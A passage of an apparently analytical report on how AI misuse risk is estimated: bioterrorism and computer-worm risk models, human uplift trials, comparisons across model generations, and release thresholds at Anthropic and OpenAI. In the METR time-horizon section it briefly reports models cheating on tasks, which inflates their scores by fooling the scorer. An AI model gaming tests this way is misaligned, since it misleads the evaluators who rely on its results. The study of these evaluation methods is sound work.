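The ranges in the PDF allow a rough estimate of that average. In 90% of simulations, deaths per year are between 146 and 35,000 without the AI, and between 1,200 and 305,000 with it. Righetti uses lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, for many of his inputs. If the results are also lognormal, the averages are about four times the medians. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 to about 58,000 a year, so the AI would add around 50,000 instead of the headline 12,000. Anyone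 weighing the benefits of a release against its expected harm needs the average, and could underestimate the harm fourfold by relying on the headline figure.

### How the tail drives the average

Righetti's instructions to his reviewers include an imaginary attack that has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 1.045 million deaths (the instructions mistakenly give 1.4 million). About 96% of that average comes from the worst outcome, even though there is a 90% chance that the attack would kill 100,000 people or fewer. Halving the estimated chance of the worst outcome would reduce the average by almost half.

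Data on past epidemics have the same problem. Most of the sources and forecasts that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore depends on events so rare that it is hard to estimate their frequency from past data.

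Righetti's more severe scenario, in which AI or other tools also help people discover dangerous viruses, shows how much the estimate depends on the upper limit for deaths in an epidemic. He raises that limit from 10 million to 100 million and the average from 2.5 million to 10 million, while the annual probability of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%. Estimated deaths per year increase from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because he assumes deadlier epidemics.

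A single figure can also mislead. Here, an extra 12,000 expected deaths a year means no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100 and perhaps a million deaths in the remaining year, not 12,000 more deaths every year. Analysts can make this clear by reporting the probability of losses above several levels. Righetti's central estimates for AI that passes both tests imply an annual chance of roughly 1% that an epidemic kills more than 10,000 people, 0.5% that one kills more than a million and 0.05% that one kills more than 10 million.

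These three figures show that the danger is rare but very large. They still need a range, because Righetti's estimate of the 1% chance ranges from 0.15% to 13%. A decision-maker who sees only "1%" might think the estimate is as reliable as a 1% error rate measured over 100,000 tests.

Converting deaths into dollars adds a value judgement. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion. At $3 million per death, which he considers defensible for a worldwide estimate, the total would be $36 billion. Because the economic estimate can fall by about two-thirds while expected deaths stay the same, it makes sense to report deaths separately, as Righetti does.

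### Using a real trial as an input

The Active Site trial is the closest study to the one that Righetti's model requires. Its 95% interval for uplift on the core sequence, −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, matches Newcombe's method, which suits small counts. The usual formula gives −8.8 to 6.1, which is too narrow for a result based on nine finishers.

Suppose we use this interval for STEM graduates and keep every other input to Righetti's model at its value without AI. At the upper end, adding 6.9 percentage points to their 1% success rate gives 7.9%, which raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.38%. The lower end would put the success rate below zero, so we set it to zero, which gives a probability of 0.13%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a small reduction in risk to more than a doubling.

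The answer changes if we transfer the uplift ratio instead. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 1% success rate by these bounds gives 0.24% to 2.6%, which puts the annual probability of an epidemic between 0.14% and 0.21%. At the upper bound, the risk rises by only about 30%, compared with 130% in the other unit, though both estimates use the same nine finishers' data.

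The trial's baseline was 6.6% and the model's is 1%, so it is unclear whether to use the difference or the ratio. An analyst who uses the difference assumes that AI would help as many extra people per hundred on the harder task as on the easier one, while one who uses the ratio assumes that the gain shrinks in proportion to the baseline. But if AI raises everyone's skill by the same amount, the ratio tends to be larger on harder tasks. Analysts should therefore report both results.

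The upper limit of 6.9 points is below Righetti's threshold of 10 points. The trial would have been good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 had not reached the threshold if it had matched his threat model, but the two differ in many ways.

| | Active Site trial | Trial assumed by Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices, 81% of them undergraduates | People with STEM degrees |
| Time | Eight weeks | Three months |
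| Task | Separate harmless tasks | One complete task, from start to finish |
| Materials | Chosen from a list | Bought by participants, with a budget of $100,000 |
| Comparison group | The internet without AI | The internet with AI models of about 2023 |

Some of these differences make the real trial easier than the assumed one and others make it harder, so they don't show whether its result is too high or too low.

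Even if the trial matched Righetti's model exactly, there would be another problem, because participants in the assumed trial have three months and a financial incentive to succeed, while real attackers may give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in at least one month of work would continue for three months, and that 8% would continue for a year. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of people who last three months and nothing to that of people who stop earlier. The average gain among everyone who put in at least a month would be about 3 points, but Righetti adds the full 10. But people who kept trying for a year might gain more than 10 points, and AI might lead more people to continue. Researchers could study these effects by recording when participants succeed and when they lose interest, though a paid volunteer's persistence is weak evidence about an attacker's.

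A trial cannot reduce the uncertainty about willingness. Righetti's 90% range for the share of capable STEM graduates who would try in a given year spans a factor of 100, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. A comparison with past bioterrorism suggested 0.01 per million, and one with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1. Police records are incomplete, and new ideologies or news coverage could change how many people are interested. Righetti thinks governments may have private information that would help, but expects this estimate to be harder to improve than the others.

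### Computer worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar approach to programs that spread from one computer to another and destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. It concludes that the main obstacle for attackers is developing "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software remotely, without the user doing anything.

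They then asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. Using past cases, a risk model and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, they concluded that this would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year. When respondents assumed this capability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

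These results are useful for deciding what to test, since a developer can check directly whether a model helps people write this kind of exploit, but less useful for deciding how much to spend on safeguards. A twofold rise to $20 billion would add $10 billion in damage, while a fivefold rise to the same total would add $16 billion. The tripled probability is also hard to act on without its baseline.

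GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The experts also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most. Even if they had agreed on the expected damage, a developer would still need to know how much of it each safeguard would prevent.

### Whether experts should estimate the outcome directly

Some people might judge the overall risk better than they can judge six separate quantities. One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the process seemed to compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

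Righetti tested this concern by asking his 11 reviewers, six experts and five "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, for both kinds of estimate. They gave a range for each quantity, saw what the model implied, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from it. Several did differ, but the model approximated the group's judgement well. Their median judgement was that AI would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's own estimate. They had all read a draft of his reasoning, which may have kept their estimates close to his.

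*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, avoids this problem by collecting forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. According to Righetti, their median estimate of the annual risk was about 0.3%, rising to about 2% in the AI scenario most similar to his. His model gives lower figures, perhaps partly because the survey also counted epidemics that start with laboratory accidents. But the risk rises about sevenfold in both.

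This agreement makes it less likely that the model's structure badly distorts the answer. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Righetti used the same survey to inform several of his inputs. Both methods could also be wrong in the same way, since they rely on people with similar knowledge and no direct experience of the event.

Group medians can also be inconsistent with each other, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Among the six experts, the median annual probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median deaths rose by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. These figures could arise even if no expert expected the AI to make epidemics less deadly. Analysts can get a consistent result by calculating each expert's change first and then summarising the changes.

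### Thin evidence and multiplied errors

Another objection is that one or two tests are too little evidence for a forecast of deaths or losses. A model can do well on Cybench for reasons that don't matter to a real attacker, and a forecast based on Cybench scores can miss skills that the benchmark doesn't test. Righetti says he defines each AI capability by a single test for simplicity, and that evaluators can combine benchmarks, trials and attempts by experts to misuse a model. SaferAI's method can also use evidence from trials and incident reports. Combining evidence addresses the objection in principle, but more tests don't help much if experts have to guess how each one relates to real-world success.

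Critics also point out that errors multiply along a chain of estimates. Suppose a model has six inputs, and each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product extends about 15-fold in each direction. If all six were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 729. In Righetti's review, the range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of potential attackers, 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths.

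The modellers' best reply is that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. An expert who calls the risk "significant" has made assumptions about the same quantities, but nobody can see or correct them. A written model also shows which assumption matters most. In Righetti's model, a more precise count of STEM graduates would change the estimate little, while better evidence about willingness could change it tenfold.

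A chain of probabilities can also produce an estimate that is too low, as happens when analysts multiply the Active Site trial's success rates for separate tasks. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error, known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". If people who can make a virus are also better than average at avoiding detection, the calculation has to use their probability of avoiding detection rather than the average person's.

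Righetti used judgement to account for this link. One reviewer found the two steps too intertwined to separate, and another argued that someone who is good at science may be terrible at avoiding detection. Asking experts about both steps together would remove one source of error, but it would make it harder to use a laboratory trial, which measures only the first step.

### Checking forecasts of rare events

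Analysts can rarely check these models against real events. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of predictions a year, but no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic for analysts to learn from. If they count 30 years without such an event, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 10%. That is ten times Righetti's estimate with AI and more than 60 times his estimate without it, so the record is consistent with both.

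Waiting for more data wouldn't help much either. If the true annual probability were 0.15%, the chance of seeing no epidemic in ten years would be 98.5%. If it were 1.05%, the chance would still be 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would barely help us tell whether AI had raised the risk sevenfold. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models.

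One response is to use broad bands instead of precise numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) rate severity and likelihood on a ten-level scale whose bands span powers of ten. This avoids suggesting that anyone can tell 0.6% from 1.05%. But a sevenfold rise in risk might stay within one band, depending on where it starts, so the scale can hide a change that matters. A numerical range also shows that an estimate is imprecise, and it loses less information.

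The steps in a chain of estimates are easier to check than its final result. Researchers can measure success in a laboratory, repeat an estimate with different experts or test whether a safeguard stops people who try to get around it. With a cyber risk model, they can also check the final result, because attacks happen every year. SaferAI's researchers argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, analysts will know they need to review it. This check isn't decisive, because losses can change for other reasons, such as better defences, but it could reveal a large error within a few years. Analysts can't expect to find errors in a model of epidemics that quickly.

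## Comparing models and model generations

A risk model takes a change in capability as its input, so analysts have to compare a new model's result with an older model's. The two numbers are comparable only if seven things stay the same:

- the task, including the time limit
- the scoring rule and whoever applies it
- the baseline
- the participants and their experience with AI
- the tools that people or models can use
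- the effort testers put into drawing out the model's ability
- the safeguards, which must be on in both tests or off in both

Testers' effort is the hardest thing to hold constant when comparing models. If every model gets the same scaffold, that scaffold can suit one model and not another, as GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench showed. Choosing the best scaffold for each model removes that bias, but the result then depends partly on how long testers spent on each model. It helps to report scores from both the shared scaffold and the best scaffold for each model.

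### Anthropic's changing ratios

Seven of the nine uplift ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from public trials come from Anthropic. Each column in the table is a different combination of task and rubric.

| Model | Acquisition plans, original rubric | Acquisition plans, updated rubric | Virus reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 1.70 | – |
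| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 1.97 |

The ratio of 2.1 comes from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 3.7. Outside contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic staff averaged 27% and 57%. The ratio was almost the same for both groups, so the choice of participants seems to have mattered little.

The rubric mattered much more. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic gives Sonnet 3.7 a ratio of 1.53, because Deloitte had since updated the rubric. The new trial's control group averaged 25%. If the earlier control average also stayed near 25% under the updated rubric, the average with Sonnet 3.7 would have dropped from about 50% to about 38%, and the new rubric alone would have removed about half of the measured gain.

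The choice of figure for Sonnet 3.7 affects which model looks more dangerous, because Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is lower than the first figure and higher than the second. Only the second comparison uses the same rubric for both models, and the trials still differed in other ways. People in the later trial could use Claude's Research tools, which Anthropic's account of the earlier trial does not mention, and the Sonnet 4 group had an early version of the model.

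The table by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the ratios for virus reconstruction without sample sizes or intervals. Their source is probably the trial that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 lists as an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for a threat model in which AI helps state programmes or similarly equipped teams, while the planning trial concerned people with basic technical training. On virus reconstruction, the ratio was slightly higher for Opus 4.5 (1.97) than for Opus 4 (1.82), though the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing 1.97 with the 2.53 for Opus 4 in the planning trial would suggest that the newer model helps people less, but those ratios come from different tasks.

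The "×" in each of these ratios means a multiple of one control group's score on one rubric, so the ratios don't share a unit. The order of the models is more robust here than the size of the gaps. Opus 4 had a higher ratio than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, but the gap was a factor of 1.65 on the plans and 1.38 on virus reconstruction.

Automated tests have the same problem. Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% on a long virology task in its own card. In the next card, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on two such tasks, and Anthropic describes this as slightly better than Sonnet 3.7. That can be true only if the tasks or the scoring changed. On a set of 33 questions graded by hand, Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 17 according to its own card and on 18 according to the next. Opus 4 beat them on 17, so it either equalled Sonnet 3.7 or did slightly worse, depending on which card's figure is used.

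### Added and accumulated uplift

In both cards, Anthropic measures success relative to what people could achieve with 2023 tools. This shows how much has changed since then, whereas a comparison with today's best public model shows what one release adds. The following completion rates are invented.

| Tools | Completion rate | Ratio to the row above | Ratio to 2023 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tools | 5% | – | – |
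| First release | 7% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second release | 10% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Third release | 14% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Fourth release | 19% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Fifth release | 26% | 1.4 | 5.2 |

In this example of the "boiling frog" problem, no single release doubles the completion rate, so a developer that worries only about a doubling would not be concerned by any of them. Together, though, the releases make people five times as likely to finish the task.

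Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial needs about 860 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the fourth release from the third, but about 84 to distinguish it from 2023 tools. Five careful trials, each comparing a model with the previous one, could therefore all report no significant uplift.

The uplift a model adds over existing models is the right measure for some questions, such as whether to withhold the model, because withholding it can't take away help that people already get from another one. But this figure depends on what competitors have released. If every developer uses its competitors' models as the baseline, each release lowers the uplift measured for the next model, and no trial measures the total uplift from all of them.

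Anthropic's Frontier Red Team compared its models with the internet because it considered the internet "the most easily accessible alternative". For many people today, the most accessible alternative is a free chatbot. Choosing the most accessible alternative used to produce much the same comparison group as choosing 2023 tools, but it no longer does.

Researchers can't fully recreate 2023 either. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and people without access to a chatbot still remember what they have learned from one. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the comparison group within a trial from the reference point that readers use to compare trials over time, and their interviewees want researchers to state both. A trial could cover both questions with three groups: one with a fixed set of tools that excludes AI, one with the best public model and one with the new model. This would add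 to the cost, and the difference between the second and third groups would usually be the least precise result.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A time horizon is expressed in hours, which sound more concrete than ratios, but it can depend heavily on scoring choices. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours of human work, depending on how it scored cheating. The AI Security Institute calculated from METR's results that horizons double every 4.2 months. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 19 months of progress.

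An invented example shows how much a scoring rule can matter. A model attempts 40 tasks of 16 hours each, solves 20 honestly, fails 10 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they leave those runs out, and 75% if they count cheating as success. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer (k = 0.5 in the formula for the time-horizon curve), these rates imply horizons of 16, 64 and 144 hours, so a difference of 25 percentage points in the success rate produces a ninefold difference in the horizon.

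Counting cheating as failure shows how often to expect a model to solve tasks without cheating, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out runs with cheating is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, which seems unlikely. Counting cheating as success partly measures how good the model is at fooling the scorer.

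This makes comparisons between generations less reliable. If an older model rarely cheated, its horizon would be about the same under all three rules, and the newer model's apparent progress would depend almost entirely on which rule the testers used. Testers should therefore publish the horizon under each rule and the share of runs with cheating.

### Shared control groups, frozen models and common tasks

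A shared control group is the simplest remedy in trials. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the same control group and rubric, so readers can compare their averages of 63% and 42% directly. The ratios of these averages to the control group's average are less reliable, because chance variation in the control group's scores affects both. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratios would have been about 3.2 and 2.1, even though each model's users had scored the same.

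Reusing control results from a trial run months earlier saves money, but participants, graders and the internet change in the meantime. Researchers could instead include the same frozen model in every trial. Suppose people with the frozen model average 50 points in the first trial and 56 in the second, where people with a new model average 62. The new model's advantage is then 6 points. Comparing its score with the first trial's would give 12, because something other than the model raised scores by 6 between trials.

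Researchers need developers' cooperation to work with frozen models. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label versions clearly and let researchers use older ones in secure settings. The label would have to cover the model and its filters, hidden instructions and tools. Developers have little commercial reason to keep retired models running, though they could do so for a few researchers at a modest cost.

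The interviewees also propose common task libraries, which several organisations would build and fund together. Anthropic's cards show why these would help. The card for Opus 4.5 lists no trial of acquisition planning, so that series of ratios ends with Opus 4. A later card lists one uplift trial on creative biology and another on virology protocols. Each change of task may have made the test more relevant but also made the result harder to compare with earlier ones. The main danger of a common library is that tasks leak into training data, or that developers train their models on similar ones. Its owners could keep the tasks confidential and replace a few at a time, so that every trial shares some tasks with the one before.

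Regrading is probably the easiest remedy. Anthropic was apparently able to publish the 1.53 figure for Sonnet 3.7 because Deloitte had applied the updated rubric to the earlier plans. If researchers keep what participants produced, they can regrade it whenever a rubric changes. Regrading doesn't work when the task or the baseline changes, because an uplift trial is, as one of Paskov's interviewees said, "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

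### Linking tests with item response theory

Item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it answers, can put results from different tests on one scale. Suppose the questions on an old test all have difficulty 0, the questions on a new test all have the same unknown difficulty, and every question has a discrimination of 1. Model A takes the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is 0. Model B takes both tests. It scores 73% on the old one, so its ability is 1, and 27% on the new one, so the new questions have difficulty 2. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%, the same percentage as Model A got on the old test, but its ability is 2 and it would score about 88% on the old test.

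This is better than comparing percentages, and it lets testers retire a saturated test while still comparing new models with old ones. But the link depends entirely on model B. If B had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 62%, its true ability would be 0.5 and the new questions would have a difficulty of only 1.5. C's ability would then also be 1.5, so the leaked answers in B's training data would have inflated the estimate for C. Using several linking models makes such errors easier to spot.

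The method also assumes that questions keep the same order of difficulty from one model to the next. A new model that can run code may easily solve calculations that every earlier model got wrong, yet do no better on questions about images. A single ability score does not show this uneven improvement. The scale also has no natural zero and no link to harm, so a gap of two units does not mean that one model is twice as dangerous.

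Researchers could put the results of human trials on a common scale in the same way if the trials shared some tasks and each participant's results were available. The control groups' scores on the shared tasks would show whether one trial's participants were more able than another's. Adjusting for that difference would be much better than comparing ratios, but it would require larger control groups than most developers have recruited.

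### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

New trials for every release would take too long, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict the uplift ratio U from benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks. Analysts would estimate the coefficients β₁ to βₙ from past trials and use them to predict U for each new minor version. Developers would run human trials as spot checks and whenever the prediction passed a preset limit.

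The proposal is sensible, but there is very little data for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers. The table by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a longer period, but its nine ratios come from four tasks, and two of the ratios are the old and new grades for Sonnet 3.7.

The virus reconstruction trial has the most consistent series, with ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 for three models. If these models had scored 30%, 40% and 50% on some benchmark, a straight line fitted to the three points would explain 91% of the variation in the ratios. It would predict a ratio of 2.35 for a model that scores 60%, but the 95% interval for that prediction would run from below zero to 5.7, so the new model might be useless to an attacker or multiply success more than fivefold. Ten comparable trials with the same scatter would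 narrow the interval to about 1.9 to 2.8. Adding benchmarks makes the problem worse, because an equation with three benchmarks would almost always fit three results perfectly, even if the scores were random numbers.

Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which benchmark predicts uplift. Suppose each past model scored the same on a biology exam as on a coding test. An equation with coefficients of 0.03 for the exam and 0 for the coding test would fit those models exactly as well as one with the coefficients swapped. For a new model that scores 50 on the exam and 80 on the coding test, the first equation predicts a ratio of 1.5 and the second predicts 2.4. Developers most need a prediction when a new kind of model breaks the old pattern, but the prediction is unreliable in that case.

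Other changes can make the equation inaccurate even when benchmark scores stay the same. People may become better at using models, or the control group may gain better tools. Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores stop rising, but uplift can keep growing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest separate sets of benchmarks for biology and cyber attacks. This should make the benchmarks more relevant, but it leaves even fewer trials for each equation.

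The regression is easiest to defend for its main proposed use, checking minor versions of a model that has already been through a trial. Even then, developers should run some spot-check trials on randomly chosen versions. If they ran trials only when the prediction was high, they would rarely discover a model that helped people more than predicted from its scores.

### Standardised scores in DRYLAB-Bench

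Another approach is to measure every model against a reference set that doesn't change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, asked 15 models to propose changes to proteins in 30 risky scenarios. They scored the proposals by looking up what laboratories had already measured for the same changes, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. The measurements come from many experiments with different units. The researchers therefore standardise each one:

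z = (measured value − average) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation come from all the protein variants in the same experiment. A score of 0 means a proposal is as risky as the average measured variant, and 1 means it is one standard deviation riskier. A refusal also scores 0. The overall score is the average across the 30 scenarios.

Standardising stops one experiment from dominating the total. When the researchers added up raw values instead, the gap between the best and worst models was 6.8 times as large on one experiment as on any other. The resulting ranking of models across all 30 scenarios correlated at 0.87 with the ranking on that experiment alone. The standardised ranking correlated at 0.99 with one based on where each proposal ranked among the measured variants.

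With a fixed reference set, adding a sixteenth model would also not change the scores of the first fifteen. Cohen's d lacks this advantage because its standard deviation depends on which people the researchers recruited. A standard deviation in one experiment does not necessarily represent the same harm as one in another, so giving all 30 scenarios equal weight is a judgement about risk that the laboratory data can't support.

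A fixed reference set doesn't hold the other conditions constant either. Wang and colleagues requested low reasoning effort to save time and money, but the Claude models don't accept that setting. The researchers also weight each proposal's score by the model's stated confidence. If three proposals score 2, 1 and 0, their average is 1.0 when the model states equal confidence in each, but about 1.5 when it states confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

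The researchers also clip the scores, replacing anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3. If the measurements followed a bell curve, only about 1 variant in 740 would exceed the upper limit. Clipping limits the effect of a single faulty measurement on the average. It also limits the effect of estimated scores, which the researchers produced with software for the roughly 16% of final proposals that no laboratory had measured.

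But the rare extremes may matter most for safety. If one model scores 12 in one scenario and 0 in the other 29, and another scores 0.3 in all 30, their unclipped averages are 0.40 and 0.30. Clipping lowers the first model's average to 0.10, which makes it look much safer than the second, even though it found the one exceptionally dangerous variant. The close agreement with the ranking by position does not show that clipping is harmless, because positions also ignore how far the top variant is ahead of the next. Reporting each model's highest measured, unclipped score alongside its clipped average would reveal such a case.

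## Setting thresholds and deciding on release

Someone has to decide which results would change a developer's decision to release a model, preferably before seeing those results. Even a careful comparison of models doesn't settle whether to release one.

### How a result becomes a decision

Developers' policies mostly follow the same sequence. Testers start with rule-out tests, which are usually cheap, and treat a low result as a sign that the model is below a capability threshold. They treat a higher result as a warning and look for better evidence, such as a trial with people. Decision-makers then judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, or if they can't tell, they add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Finally, they judge the risk that remains despite the safeguards and whether the model's benefits justify it.

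Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 included two long virology tasks with limits of this kind. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out the threshold, a score above 80% counted as evidence that the model had reached it, and a score in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the upper limit, and 72% on the second, between the two limits.

Which of these zones a model falls into depends on how many attempts it gets. The score on the second task was a "pass@5", the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with a pass@5 of 72% would score about 22% with one attempt and 92% with ten, so the number of attempts alone could move it from the bottom zone to the top one.

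### Anthropic's limits of 5× and 2.8×

For its trial of attack planning, Anthropic set limits on the uplift ratio. A ratio of 5 or more would create "significant additional risk", and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic didn't say how it would treat a ratio between the two. How high people with the model must score to reach each limit depends on the control group's score.

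| Control group's score | Score at 2.8× | Score at 5× |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 25% (the actual result) | 70% | 125% |
| 40% | 112% | 200% |

If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could reach the upper limit in the actual trial. If the control score were above about 36%, no model could even exceed 2.8×, so every model would count as acceptable however much it helped.

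Anthropic also gave the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it means the gain divided by the score with the model, because a ratio of 5 then gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. They would have found a plain difference more natural, but that also produces an impossible score, since adding 80 points to 25% makes 105%. By their formula, the limit of 2.8× corresponds to a raw uplift of 0.64, and Opus 4's result to 0.60.

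Ho and Berg's broader criticism is that readers can't tell where the limits came from. Anthropic cites a threat analysis and says its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, but it published neither in the system card. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how much expected harm a ratio of 2.8 represents. Ho and Berg accept that publishing the rubric might help an attacker, but they doubt that this risk explains every omission, since the range of possible scores seems harmless to reveal. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear limits for any individual test, so Anthropic's limits were open to criticism partly because it had published them.

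### Why Opus 4 received extra safeguards

Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, so it would have passed by 7 percentage points if the limit of 2.8 had been applied literally. Anthropic instead said the result was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which was sensible after such a small trial. The other tests did not settle the question either.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
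|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allowed release under the existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the company had to show that the model was safe. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters on biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the decision provisional and said Anthropic might remove the protections if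 further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, because it was plausible from the evidence, though not established, that the model could give amateurs serious help.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections, even though it also beat the experts' average and scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic noted that the model stayed below the 80% limit and that expert testers found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. The decision may well have been right, but nobody could have predicted it from the published limits alone.

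The threshold was also ambiguous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes it in one passage as help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, and in another as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helps with only one of these stages could meet the second description but not the first.

### The move towards overall judgement

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced this structure in February 2026. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), says that pre-set capability levels were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. It describes the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick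 biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

The same difficulty arose outside biology. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that to rule this out it had relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

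Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but it no longer says in advance which test results would show that a model has reached one. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, estimating the remaining risk for each threat and explaining whether the benefits justify it.

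Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists on a well-resourced team developing new weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The baseline for CB-2 is what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

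In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it applied protections aimed at both. Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because a model can speed up a team's work without replacing the specialist the team lacks. But the CB-2 finding depends on how that threshold is defined, and Anthropic had revised the definition only in May, saying the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the model would also have stayed below the earlier threshold.

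To show that a model has reached CB-2, testers would need evidence about every stage from design to use, and they can't ethically test the whole process. They can conclude that it hasn't if the model still seems to fall short at just one stage. This makes "not reached" easier to defend even if everyone involved is honest, which is a good reason to add safeguards before a finding is certain.

Even the numbers Anthropic kept in the rewrite needed clarification. One sign that AI is automating AI research is that it doubles the rate of progress. The February text left unclear whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In its example, improvements in computing and algorithms combine to a factor of 9 in a normal year. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.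 Simply doubling the 9 would wrongly give 18.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines thresholds by what a model could do in the world. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. In biology, High means giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Ho and Berg consider these levels fairly similar to Anthropic's.

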